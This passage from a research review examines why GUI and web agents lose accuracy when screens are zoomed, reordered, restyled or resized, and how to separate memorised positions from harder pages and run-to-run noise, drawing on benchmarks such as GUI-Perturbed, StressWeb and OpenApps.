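A spread of 5 points also does not show that the versions are equally difficult, because this much noise could easily obscure a real difference of that size. At a success rate of about 20%, a researcher would need roughly 1,000 independent attempts on each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With only 45 attempts per version, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 15 points.

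### Why the unchanged interface needs repeated runs

Formulas for noise assume independence, which may not hold for agents and websites. A more direct way to measure noise is to run the agent again on the unchanged interface and see how much the results differ.

Interpreting a flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs, requires knowing how often outcomes flip when the interface stays the same. If an agent solves a task with probability p on every attempt, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With no interface change, 42% of outcomes would flip between two runs for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, and 9.5% would flip for one that succeeds 95% of the time. A flip rate of 15% after an interface change could therefore reflect a strong effect or none.

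Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues included such a baseline in their test of cosmetic changes. They ran each OSWorld task three times on the ordinary desktop, then compared those results with a second set that combined one of the ordinary runs with two runs on altered desktops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of its ordinary runs but passed all three on only 61.2% of the tasks. In the set with altered desktops, it passed all three on 55.7%. Of the 14.5-point drop from 70.2% to 55.7%, 9 points occurred with no change to the desktop, so only the other 5.5 can be attributed to the altered desktops. Without the baseline, the whole drop might have been attributed to the changes in wallpaper and icons.

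A baseline is still needed when the randomness is removed from a model's choices. In the same study, three smaller models ran with settings meant to produce the same output for the same input, yet they still passed some tasks on one run and failed them on another. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of its attempts but passed all three attempts on only 20.5% of tasks. The desktop can still vary between runs, as it does when recordings are replayed.

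The baseline matters most when researchers test only the tasks that an agent has already solved. This excludes tasks beyond the agent's ability, but it also favors tasks that the agent solved by luck. An agent that solves every task 70% of the time will appear to fall from 100% to about 70% on the next run, even if the interface stays the same. El Hattami and colleagues measured how often agents repeated their successes on WebArena tasks without redesigning the sites. Over three further runs, their own system retained 91.7% of its initial successes, and the next best method retained 76.2%. If the sites had changed between runs, researchers could easily have blamed the second method's losses on the change.

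### What each explanation predicts

A fall in performance on a changed interface can come from a memorized position, a page that is harder to use, or run-to-run variation. Each leaves different evidence:

| Evidence | Memorized position | Harder page | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clicks | Land where the target used to be | Land on similar elements or just outside the target | Have no special link to the old layout |
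| People | Do as well as before | Are slower or fail more often | Do as well as before |
| Models not trained on the original layout | Do as well as before | Also do worse | Vary between runs but don't get worse overall |
| Direction of flips | Mostly worse | Mostly worse | Equal in both directions |
| Repeating the original test | Produces fewer flips than the change | Produces fewer flips than the change | Produces just as many flips |

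McNemar's test can rule out noise as the whole explanation, but it can't distinguish a memorized position from a harder page, since either would make most flips go from success to failure. Equal numbers of flips in each direction don't prove that the cause is noise, because a change such as a new color scheme might make some buttons easier to find and others harder, and the two effects could cancel out. Only repeated runs on the original interface can show whether there are more flips than usual.

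The location of missed clicks is the most direct evidence for memorization. After zooming out, Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been, and they concluded that the models had memorized positions. But they do not say how often this happened, and a model may click the old spot without having memorized the page. The spot may now contain a similar button, or the model may expect a search box at the top of any page because most sites put one there. A researcher could check for this by counting how often a model that never trained on the original layout clicks the same spot.

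Untrained models also help to measure how much harder a page has become. If T is the success rate of a model trained on the original interface and U is that of the same model before this training, the loss that training adds is

(T_original − T_changed) − (U_original − U_changed).

Suppose the trained model falls from 80% to 50% and the untrained one from 40% to 30%. The page accounts for roughly 10 of the 30 points the trained model lost, and the other 20 are specific to what it learned in training, which could be a position but also an exact label or a sequence of steps. The comparison is uninformative when the untrained model already scores near zero. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, solved only 0.7% of the *TimeWarp* tasks before training, so its score could not fall by 10 points however hard a new version was.

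Human results have limits too, because people and models find different things difficult. A person may easily read small text on a zoomed-out page that a model cannot read in a reduced copy of the screenshot. It is better to change one thing at a time. If a researcher moves a button without shrinking it, covering it or pushing it off the screen, the page should be about as easy to use as before, so a large drop in the agent's performance is much harder to explain by difficulty alone.

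## Moving and rescaling what is on the screen

Three grounding models performed worse at 70% zoom, which Wang and colleagues attributed to memorized positions. But zooming out also shrinks every target, and later research on target size makes the smaller targets a serious alternative explanation.

### Three related models on the same 390 cases

GUI-Perturbed tests three 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their later training. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, is the common base. UI-TARS-1.5 adds training on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, including 18.4 million labeled elements. GTA1 starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicking the right element. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding benchmark with one screenshot and one instruction per case, the three score 88.8%, 89.7% and 92.4%.

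The table shows how often each model hit the target on the original and zoomed pages, averaged over answers with and without written reasoning. Direct instructions name the target, while relational instructions locate it relative to a nearby element.

| Model and instruction | Original page | 70% zoom | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9% (83.6–90.0) | 83.6% (79.9–87.2) | 3.3 ± 3.6 |
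| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0% (88.1–93.8) | 84.9% (81.3–88.3) | 6.2 ± 3.5 |
| GTA1, direct | 92.8% (90.3–95.3) | 89.2% (86.0–92.2) | 3.6 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0% (40.1–49.9) | 40.1% (35.3–45.0) | 4.9 ± 4.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0% (30.4–39.7) | 29.6% (25.0–34.2) | 5.4 ± 4.3 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8% (61.0–70.4) | 57.8% (52.9–62.7) | 7.9 ± 4.5 |

The ranges in parentheses are the study's 95% intervals. The margins on the drops are rough 95% estimates derived from the flip rates, with each case counted once. Both columns use the same cases, so the drops are not in doubt just because the intervals for the original and zoomed pages overlap in every row. Only the drop for Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions is small enough to be due to chance.

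Restyling the page and shuffling its buttons did little net harm. Scores fell by 1.3 to 2.8 points on direct instructions, and changed by between -1.0 and +0.3 points on relational ones. Shrinking the text had no detectable effect in any of the 12 configurations, although the reduction was mild.

Smaller text still reversed 11% of individual outcomes, not far below the 15% for zooming and restyling. Some of these reversals would probably have occurred on an unchanged page. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) had four grounding models answer the same instruction on the same screenshot eight times, with some randomness in each answer. In 23.1% of cases, the eight answers included both hits and misses. Two answers picked at random from the same eight would therefore differ in outcome in roughly 6% to 13% of all cases, depending on how evenly the hits and misses were split.

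Noise could account for a large part of the 15% if the GUI-Perturbed models also chose their answers with some randomness, but for much less if they always gave their most probable answer. Wang and colleagues' results do vary a little. They report two sets of scores for the same UI-TARS-1.5 model, with average accuracy on original pages of 63.0% in one and 63.3% in the other. Noise matters less for zooming, which produced twice as many losses as gains.

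### Finding an element by its neighbor

Changing the instruction lowered accuracy far more than changing the page did. On original pages, accuracy was lower with relational instructions than with direct ones, by 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 points for UI-TARS-1.5. Relational instructions can mislead a model that only matches words, because "the button above 'Email'" contains the label of the wrong element. Wang and colleagues saw a similar mistake with a direct instruction, when a model asked to click the "First Name" text box clicked its label instead of the field below.

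Training on more interface data did not steadily improve this skill. Relational accuracy fell from 45.0% in the base model to 35.0% in UI-TARS-1.5, then rose to 65.8% in GTA1. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to imitate recorded answers may weaken spatial reasoning and that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks teaches it better. That is plausible, but the developers changed the training data along with the method, so we can't tell from these three models which change mattered. Written reasoning narrowed the gap for UI-TARS-1.5 from 63.3 to 48.7 points but made GTA1 less accurate with both kinds of instruction.

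Relational accuracy fell at 70% zoom, and for Qwen2.5-VL and GTA1 it fell by more points than direct accuracy. Stored positions could explain this. Zooming out leaves "above" and "to the left of" unchanged, so a model that works out where elements stand relative to one another should cope with it. But a relational instruction requires the model to find two elements, the neighbor and the target, and zooming out makes both smaller. We would therefore expect relational accuracy to fall more than direct accuracy even in a model that had stored no positions.

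### Do the models store positions?

The best evidence for stored positions is still that Wang and colleagues saw clicks land where the target had been before the zoom. Inaccurate aim at a smaller button would not normally put a click there. But Wang and colleagues did not count these clicks. If they make up most of the extra misses, the case for stored positions is strong, but if they are only a handful among hundreds of misses, they explain little of the drop.

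Other errors in the same study look more like poor aim. One model chose the right "Done" button but clicked the wrong spot. Another correctly described a "Notifications" item as between two others in a sidebar, but gave coordinates that did not match that description. Such errors should become more common as targets shrink.

The results from shuffling buttons also count against the claim. Shuffling puts a different button in a familiar place, so it should mislead an agent that relies on stored coordinates at least as much as zooming does. Yet it barely reduced average accuracy. This is not conclusive, because shuffling may have left many targets in place or moved them only slightly, and Wang and colleagues do not report how far each one moved.

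The base model, Qwen2.5-VL, also loses accuracy at 70% zoom, by 3.3 points on direct instructions and 4.9 on relational ones. The drops in UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1 are 0.3 to 3.0 points larger, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points, so there is no clear sign that extra training on interfaces made the models more dependent on a fixed scale. However, Qwen2.5-VL's training already included some agent data, so it isn't a baseline without any interface training.

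It is also unclear whether any of the models were trained on these particular pages, and a model cannot have memorized the layout of a page that was not in its training data. A model that has only learned where search boxes usually are could also make errors after a redesign, but that general knowledge would often help on unfamiliar sites, where a coordinate memorized from one page would be useless.

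### How small is too small?

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of size by cropping screenshots around the target, so that it filled a larger share of the image. They call this share the target's occupancy:

occupancy = area of the target / area of the visible image.

In tests of up to eight models on five grounding benchmarks, a suitable crop turned 24.1% of the misses on full screenshots into hits, and only 1.3% of the hits into misses. For the misses that became hits, the target typically needed to fill only 0.32% of the image, which is about the size of a 115-by-58-pixel button on a 1920-by-1080 screen. Accuracy usually peaked when the crop kept between 6.25% and 25% of the original screenshot, and it fell with tighter crops, which cut away useful context.

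Size explains the pattern better than a tendency to click the middle of the image does. A crop centered on the target moves it to the middle, so a model with that tendency would also gain from cropping. But the tendency would help most with the tightest crops, where the target covers more of the middle, and accuracy declined with those crops.

Zooming out to 70%, by contrast, cuts a target's occupancy roughly in half, so a button that filled 0.32% of the screen would fill about 0.16%. In an ordinary browser, it also brings more of the page into view, including elements that a model could confuse with the target. These effects could produce a drop like the one in GUI-Perturbed even if the model had not memorized any positions. Liu and colleagues did not test the same pages, so we cannot use their results to determine how much of the drop comes from size.

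### Moving a target without shrinking it

Moving the target without changing its size would settle the question, and Liu and colleagues nearly did this in another experiment. They placed a screenshot, at its original size, in a random cell of a canvas of one, two or four cells, and filled the other cells with unrelated screenshots. The target kept its size in pixels and its immediate neighbors but often appeared in a new place.

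Accuracy fell for most models. The larger canvas moved the target, but it also added clutter and made the target a smaller share of the image. Comparing the same target in each of the four cells of one canvas would remove most of this problem, since the amount of clutter and the target's size would be the same in every cell.

A cleaner test would show the same page at several positions on a fixed-size canvas with blank margins, without changing the size or spacing of the page's elements. A model that reads the page should do about equally well at every position, while one that relies on a stored coordinate should do well only near the position it learned. Because blank margins look unusual, researchers should compare results across canvas positions rather than with results on the ordinary page.

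The existing GUI-Perturbed data could also help distinguish reliance on stored positions from imprecise aim, because zooming moves some targets much farther than others but shrinks them all by the same proportion. Stored positions would cause more losses among targets that moved farther than others of similar size, while imprecise aim would cause more losses among the smallest targets, however far they had moved.

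### Whole tasks on distorted pages

A grounding test allows one click, but an agent working through a whole task can notice a miss and try again. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recover when what is on the screen is moved or rescaled. It used ten websites generated for the test, including a shop, a calendar and a food delivery service. Agents had up to 100 steps for each of the 149 tasks, and a program checked how many intermediate milestones they reached.

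One altered version, called Chaos, shifts and rotates elements and changes the size of text. Another, called Noise, alters the code beneath the page by splitting up text, changing attributes and adding hidden or decoy elements. The scores are the percentage of milestones reached:

| Model | Original site | Chaos | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7% | 44.9% | 49.2% |
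| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 38.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 53.7% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 49.6% |
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.8% | 57.9% |

The average loss is 8.1 points under Chaos and 4.0 under Noise. All eight models did worse under each change. If a change made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Computer science graduate students completed every task on all three versions, with an average of seven steps on each. The altered sites were therefore still usable, though step counts do not show whether people took longer to read a rotated label.

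These losses are poor evidence that the models memorized positions. The researchers had just generated the sites, so the models could not have learned their layouts. The agents also saw the page's HTML along with screenshots. They were told to select elements by text or attributes, which works wherever an element is on the page, and to use coordinates only if this repeatedly failed.

Chaos may instead have made the screenshots harder to read or caused elements to cover one another. Agents repeated exactly the same action at least once in 72.5% of their attempts under Chaos, up from 58.4% on the original sites. This is consistent with clicks not having the intended effect, but it does not show why. Chaos combines movement, rotation and resizing, so the experiment cannot show how much harm movement alone would do.

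Bai and colleagues also changed what a click does. On some elements, a single click only selected the item, and the agent had to double-click to open it. The average score fell to 26.2% when agents were not told about the change and to 31.3% when they were told in writing. Both scores are far below the 45.8% under Chaos, so the agents coped better with distorted pages than with familiar-looking buttons that worked differently.

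*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that visual disturbances did less harm than other kinds. It tested seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, using GPT-5.5 in six of the agents and Claude Opus 4.8 in the seventh. Visual disturbances reduced success by 16.0% in relative terms, compared with 23.1% for changes in how controls behave, 26.7% for misleading content and 35.3% for delays and interruptions. The visual category includes pop-up banners, embedded videos and small text as well as a rotated phone screen, so the 16.0% drop does not measure the effect of movement alone.

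Their score also understates how much less reliable an agent has become, because it counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on each attempt fell from 70% to 50%, a relative drop of 29%, the best-of-three score would fall only from 97% to 88%, a relative drop of 10%.

Agents that click coordinates generally lost less performance under visual disturbances than agents that select elements from a list. The coordinate-clicking agents choose new coordinates from each screenshot, and giving coordinates as output does not imply having memorized them. If these agents usually replayed stored positions, we might expect them to lose more performance than the others. Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory because the agents differ in many other respects.

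### Screen resolution

Researchers can change the resolution of the desktop, which may rearrange its windows, or only resize the screenshot that the model receives. EchoPath's replays still completed most tasks at a lower desktop resolution. Resizing the screenshot leaves the layout intact. If an image of 1280 by 720 pixels shrinks to half its width and height, a Submit button at (1100, 650) moves to (550, 325), but it is still 86% of the way across and 90% of the way down. A policy that stored the pixel coordinates would therefore miss the button, but not if it had stored the percentages instead.

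Scores are much lower on high-resolution benchmarks, although resolution is not the only reason. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), a method for training interface agents, most screenshots in ScreenSpot-v2 are below 2560 by 1440 pixels, while those in ScreenSpot-Pro reach 5120 by 2880 and are denser, with smaller targets. Qwen2.5-VL scores 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 27.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Icons are especially difficult. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B hit 69.8% of text targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but 20.0% of icons.

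Very large images can also overload the part of a model that processes them. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026), a study of grounding with diffusion models, reports this problem with screenshots from Mind2Web. Randomly cropping the images while keeping the target visible, combined with correcting the boxes around some targets, raised success by 2.68 points. The study does not separate the effects of the two changes.

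Smaller images lose detail. *ToolTok* (2026), which trains agents to reach a target through a series of tool calls, tested several grounding models on resized screenshots and found that all of them usually scored slightly lower, which it attributes to information lost in resizing.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, found a much larger effect on whole tasks. They ran nine models on OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks and reduced the screenshots from 1920 by 1080 to 960 by 540 pixels. The success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 11.7%, that of UI-TARS-72B from 22.4% to 14.3%, and that of UI-TARS-7B from 16.2% to 10.0%. The other six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also did worse, but none had solved more than 11% of the tasks with full-size screenshots, so their scores could not fall far. Current models may respond differently, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved about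 70% of OSWorld in the replay study, far more than any of these nine.

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the loss of 12.5 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Sun and colleagues observed clicks that missed their targets, although nothing on the desktop had moved. The agent may have missed because the smaller image shows less detail, with a quarter of the pixels and 16-pixel-high text reduced to 8. Another possibility is that the clicks were not converted to desktop coordinates. A click at (480, 270) on the small image corresponds to (960, 540) on the desktop, but the published procedure resizes the screenshot and includes no step for converting the click back. Without that conversion, an agent could identify the right button and still miss it.

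Sun and colleagues also trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further on disturbed screens and paired it with a monitor that summarizes what has changed. The combined agent raised the success rate from 24.2% to 27.8% on the ordinary desktop, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% with half-size screenshots. Varied training may help an agent ignore a distraction, but it cannot restore text that is too small to read.

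## Changing the order of elements and items

Reordering a list moves its items without shrinking or distorting them, so it avoids the main problem with zooming. But it can reveal two different habits: an agent may have learned the correct item's usual position, or it may tend to choose the first item on any page. If a test shop's pages never change and always list the correct laptop first, an agent with either habit gets a perfect score. If the correct laptop is always third, an agent that learned its position still succeeds, while one that tends to choose the first item fails even on the original page.

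### Why order matters to an agent that reads text

A language model reads its input as a sequence, so a program must list a page's elements in some order, even if they sit side by side on the screen. The usual method follows the page's tree, listing each element and then everything inside it before moving on to the next. *Region4Web* (2026) describes the format used by BrowserGym, a software package for running web agents. This format puts each element that has accessible content on its own line and uses indentation to show which elements are inside others.

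An agent can use the order of elements to tell which ones belong together. Suppose a shop's list reads "Blue kettle", "$30", "Add to cart", "Red kettle", "$25", "Add to cart". The agent can tell that the second button buys the red kettle because the button comes after that name. If we shuffle the lines, nothing in the text distinguishes the two buttons.

Information about grouping and order can be lost even without shuffling. BrowserGym removes wrapper elements that have no properties, which can turn separate groups into one flat list. To prevent this, *Region4Web* keeps wrappers that contain several visible branches. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the accessibility tree may also present elements in an order that is hard for a model to interpret on sites with poor support for assistive technology.

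### Shuffling every element on a page

Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024), in *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, measured how much agents depend on this order. They used VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve both images and text. The agent received a text list of elements and a screenshot with matching numbered labels. The researchers shuffled the list and renumbered the labels but did not change the page.

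To save money, they tested only about 54 easy tasks, all of which the original GPT-4V agent had solved before.

| What the agent received | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| All text, in the page's order | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| All text, in random order | 37.0% | 44.4% in one table, 37.0% in another |
| No visible text, in the page's order | 35.2% | Not tested |

Shuffling the list hurt Gemini's performance almost as much as removing the visible text, although image captions remained in both cases. This comparison is based on Gemini alone. Its loss of 27 points is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two GPT-4V figures differ by only four tasks.

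Chi and colleagues reran the tasks in the usual order, so lucky first attempts in the baseline do not explain the losses. But their selection still favors tasks for which the usual order works well. The original agent solved only 15% of the whole benchmark, so shuffling could not have lowered its success rate there by 27 points.

Two other orderings help explain the loss. One lists elements from left to right and top to bottom, and the other uses a statistical method, t-SNE, to keep elements that are close on the screen close in the list. GPT-4V succeeded on 53.7% of tasks with the first and 61.1% with the second, well above its results with random order. The researchers also saw agents use neighboring elements as clues. Shuffling therefore seems to hurt mainly by separating elements that belong together, which would make the list harder for a person to use too. The loss is weak evidence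 that the agents had memorized an order.

The effect was smaller on OmniACT, a set of tasks on desktop and web screenshots. Models scored about 4 to 8 points lower with random order than with the best alternative, depending on the model and on how the elements were found.

GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old, and many newer agents receive no element list. Later experiments have mostly reordered the options an agent chooses between, such as products or tools, rather than every element on a page.

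### Why a test has to balance positions

If a better product is always listed first, nobody can tell whether an agent chose it for its quality or its place. Counterbalancing solves this by showing each item in each place equally often. With two products, let a be the share of trials in which the agent chooses product X when X comes first, and b the share when X comes second. Then:

preference for X = (a + b) / 2

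effect of order = a − b

An agent that always picks the first of two options chooses a given product 100% of the time when it is listed first and 0% of the time when it is listed second. Its average is 50%, the same as for an agent that chooses at random. Counterbalancing therefore keeps an effect of order from being mistaken for a preference for a product, but researchers also have to report the two orders separately, because the average doesn't distinguish a strong habit from indifference.

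Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this design to study how marketing affects AI shoppers. They showed models two products with matching specifications, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raised its price in steps. They split each batch of 24 trials equally among the four combinations of which product carried the sentence and which product came first.

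GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. This looks like a small bias, but in many trials the price or the sentence settled the matter. Because the design is balanced, such trials should split evenly between first and second place. If order decides a share s of the trials, always in favor of the first option, the first-place rate is

(1 − s)/2 + s = (1 + s)/2.

A rate of 56.3% then means that order determined the choice in about 13% of the trials. When the added sentence had little influence, the rate rose to about 65%, which corresponds to 30% of trials. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models.

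Making the options identical measures the effect of order more directly. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked models to choose between two software tools with identical descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano each chose the first tool about 86% of the time, or about 72 points more often than the second. For nano, this gap fell to 47 points when the descriptions differed but were equally good, and to zero when one tool did not cover the region or language the task required. In a separate exploratory test with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool only 21% of the time.

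A preference for the first or second option can also vary from run to run. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. GPT-3.5 made one of these comparisons twice on the same day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

### Eight products in random places

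Shops usually show more than two products, often in a grid. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, with random positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The agent saw a screenshot and chose one product for "a typical person".

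The researchers estimated the effect of each place with a conditional logit model. It gives every product j a score U_j, which adds up contributions from the product itself, its row, its column, its price and so on. The probability of choosing product j is

exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where the sum runs over all eight products. A contribution of β multiplies the odds of choosing a product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row contributes 1.224, so it multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

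The table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. An agent with no preference would choose each place 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Odds in top row relative to bottom row | Top left | Most favored place | Least favored place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.4 | 11% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 37% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
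| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 13% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models prefer the top row, but only GPT-4.1 prefers the top left corner, where an English reader would start. The term "first-place preference" therefore oversimplifies the models' preferences in a grid.

The positions an agent favors can change with the model, even when the shop stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favored the bottom row, with odds of 0.93 for the top row relative to the bottom, while the official release that replaced it favored the top row, with odds of 1.8. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their main experiment, the official release's odds rose from 1.4 in early August 2025 to 1.9 in late September, while results for the other two models barely changed.

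The models also favored certain positions when they did not see a page. Given the products as a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 had 7.5 times the odds of choosing a product in first place as in last place, and GPT-4.1 had 2.9 times. Gemini favored third place. When the models saw screenshots, telling them to ignore position weakened their preferences only a little. For example, Claude's odds for the top row fell from 3.5 to 2.8.

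A clear instruction helped much more. When the task named a brand, color or budget that only one product matched, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose the wrong product, wherever the right one appeared. Claude Sonnet 4 made mistakes only on color, in 3.8% of trials.

Order can still matter when a question has a right answer but is hard for the model. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), reordering the options lowered a model's accuracy by an average of 10.4 points across seven datasets. Two standard corrections, which apply the same adjustment to every question, did not help. The errors therefore seem to depend mostly on the question rather than on a preference for one position. A redesigned model that processes each option identically in every order lost no accuracy.

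### Place or label?

In many tests, the first item is also labeled "A" or "1", as often happens when an agent works from numbered labels on a screenshot. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) varied position and label separately on images of store shelves. They arranged the products using a Latin square, a set of arrangements in which each product occupies each position exactly once. They also assigned the letters in reading order, reverse order or random order.

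Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna all favored products labeled A and products near the top of the image. The letter A multiplied the odds of a choice by up to 8.8, and the models' preference for the top was several times stronger than people's. Qwen3.8-Flash still chose A 45.3% of the time when the researchers painted over the products in real shelf photos, leaving only gray shapes and letters and no way to judge the products. An even choice would have given 9.0%.

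Labels only partly explain why models favor certain positions. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model pick the best image for each of 300 prompts, and replaced the letter labels with two-character codes unrelated to order. The model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if it had favored no position.

### Moving one item on a real page

*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an item's position on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. Agents had to find the best laptop, hotel or other item, and could scroll before clicking. The researchers moved the first item on each page elsewhere and ran 50 attempts per version. They also used a language model to check whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the item.

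| Agent | Clicks: first place | Clicks: last place | Mentions: first place | Mentions: last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | 0.8% | 64.8% | 14.8% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 12.0% | 55.0% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 32.7% |

Some agents probably never scrolled far enough to see the item in last place. This cannot easily explain the whole drop, because GLM-4.1V-9B mentioned the item almost as often as before but clicked it about a ninth as often. An agent may also reasonably expect a shop to list better matches first, which would make a low position a reason to doubt the item.

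Moving the item to a sidebar reduced clicks to between 5.5% and 13%, but a sidebar can make an item look like an advertisement. Yu and colleagues' significance tests show a clear effect for the move to last place (p = 0.0003), but not for the moves to the middle (p = 0.10) or the sidebar (p = 0.28). The experiment moved only the item that the site had put first, so it cannot show how much any item would gain from being moved to the top.

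*Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) rearranged pages for a different purpose. In one task of its benchmark, WebRRSBench, a program deletes, inserts or moves parts of a page and a model summarizes what the page is for. All 11 models' scores fell, by 0.3 points for GPT-5 at the least and 7.5 for Qwen-VL-Plus at the most.

This is weak evidence about clicking, because the program leaves the page's main button where it was and the model doesn't have to find it. The score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by people, which may be why GPT-5 scored only 18.5, the lowest of all the models, before any change. Deleting or adding content can also alter what a good summary should include.

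### Telling a learned place from a general preference

The mock shop put its products in new places every time, so the models had no fixed layout to memorize, but they still favored certain places. A preference for the first item or the top row is therefore not evidence that a model has memorized a site. The preference may come from the many real pages in the model's training data that put the best results first.

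To test whether an agent has learned a position, researchers could train it on a frozen page where the correct item is always third, then test it with every item appearing in every position equally often. If the agent chooses whichever item is third more often than it did before training, it has learned the position. If it favors the first position both before and after training, it has a general preference. Training with the correct item first would make it hard to tell a learned position from a general preference.

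The closest evidence comes from *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, which studied lists of options rather than web pages. It compared several ways of training on the same questions. The model that always saw each question's options in the same order during training lost more accuracy from reordering than the models that saw them in varied orders. But varying the order helped only slightly. Reordering lowered accuracy by 10.4 points without this extra training and by 9.8 points in one version with it.

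## Changing colors, fonts, language and personal settings

A dark theme changes the colors of an app but usually leaves every button where it was. A script that clicks stored coordinates would still work, so an agent that fails in the dark theme must depend on something other than position. Results from a new font or language are harder to interpret, because wider or longer text can move buttons. Changing personal content, such as the posts in someone's feed, changes both the items on the screen and their positions.

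### Six apps in eight versions

Ullrich and colleagues tested styling and text separately in OpenApps, which consists of a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. They chose fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, and ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in eight versions of the apps. One version was the default, three had a different style, and four had different text. Of those four, one was translated into German, and the others had longer, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner with the false message that the task is complete.

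The table gives average success over all fifteen tasks for six models, in percent.

| Model | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark | German | Longer | Misleading | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 84 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 77 | 76 | 69 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 42 | 43 | 5 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL | 21 | 29 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
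| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kimi-VL's success ranged from 4% to 63% across the versions, excluding tasks it never solved in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, the range was 2% to 29%. Kimi-VL did best with a styling change, black and white, and worst with text changes, either German or adversarial text. When only the styling changed, its score over all fifteen tasks stayed between 12% and 29%.

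The black-and-white version and the script font did not lower average success across the six models. The dark theme lowered it by about 9 points, but more than two-thirds of that loss came from UI-TARS. Each of the four text changes lowered the average by 3 to 6 points.

UI-TARS was the only one of the six that worked from screenshots alone. The others also received the accessibility tree, which new colors and fonts leave unchanged, so they could still find a button by its text if they misread the screenshot. In a smaller test, GPT-4o with the tree completed every task in all six combinations of theme and language. Without the tree, its success rate never exceeded 11%, so a change of theme could not have lowered it much.

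All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The two strongest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also the steadiest in relative terms, so the results may overstate how sensitive current agents are.

### Why one agent failed in the dark

The fall in UI-TARS's success from 41% to 5% is too large to be chance. Even with only three attempts per task, it amounts to more than four standard errors. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast could be the reason, but their own test of screen resolution makes this doubtful:

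| Screen size | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 64% | 76% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 52% | 70% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 42% | 42% | 47% |

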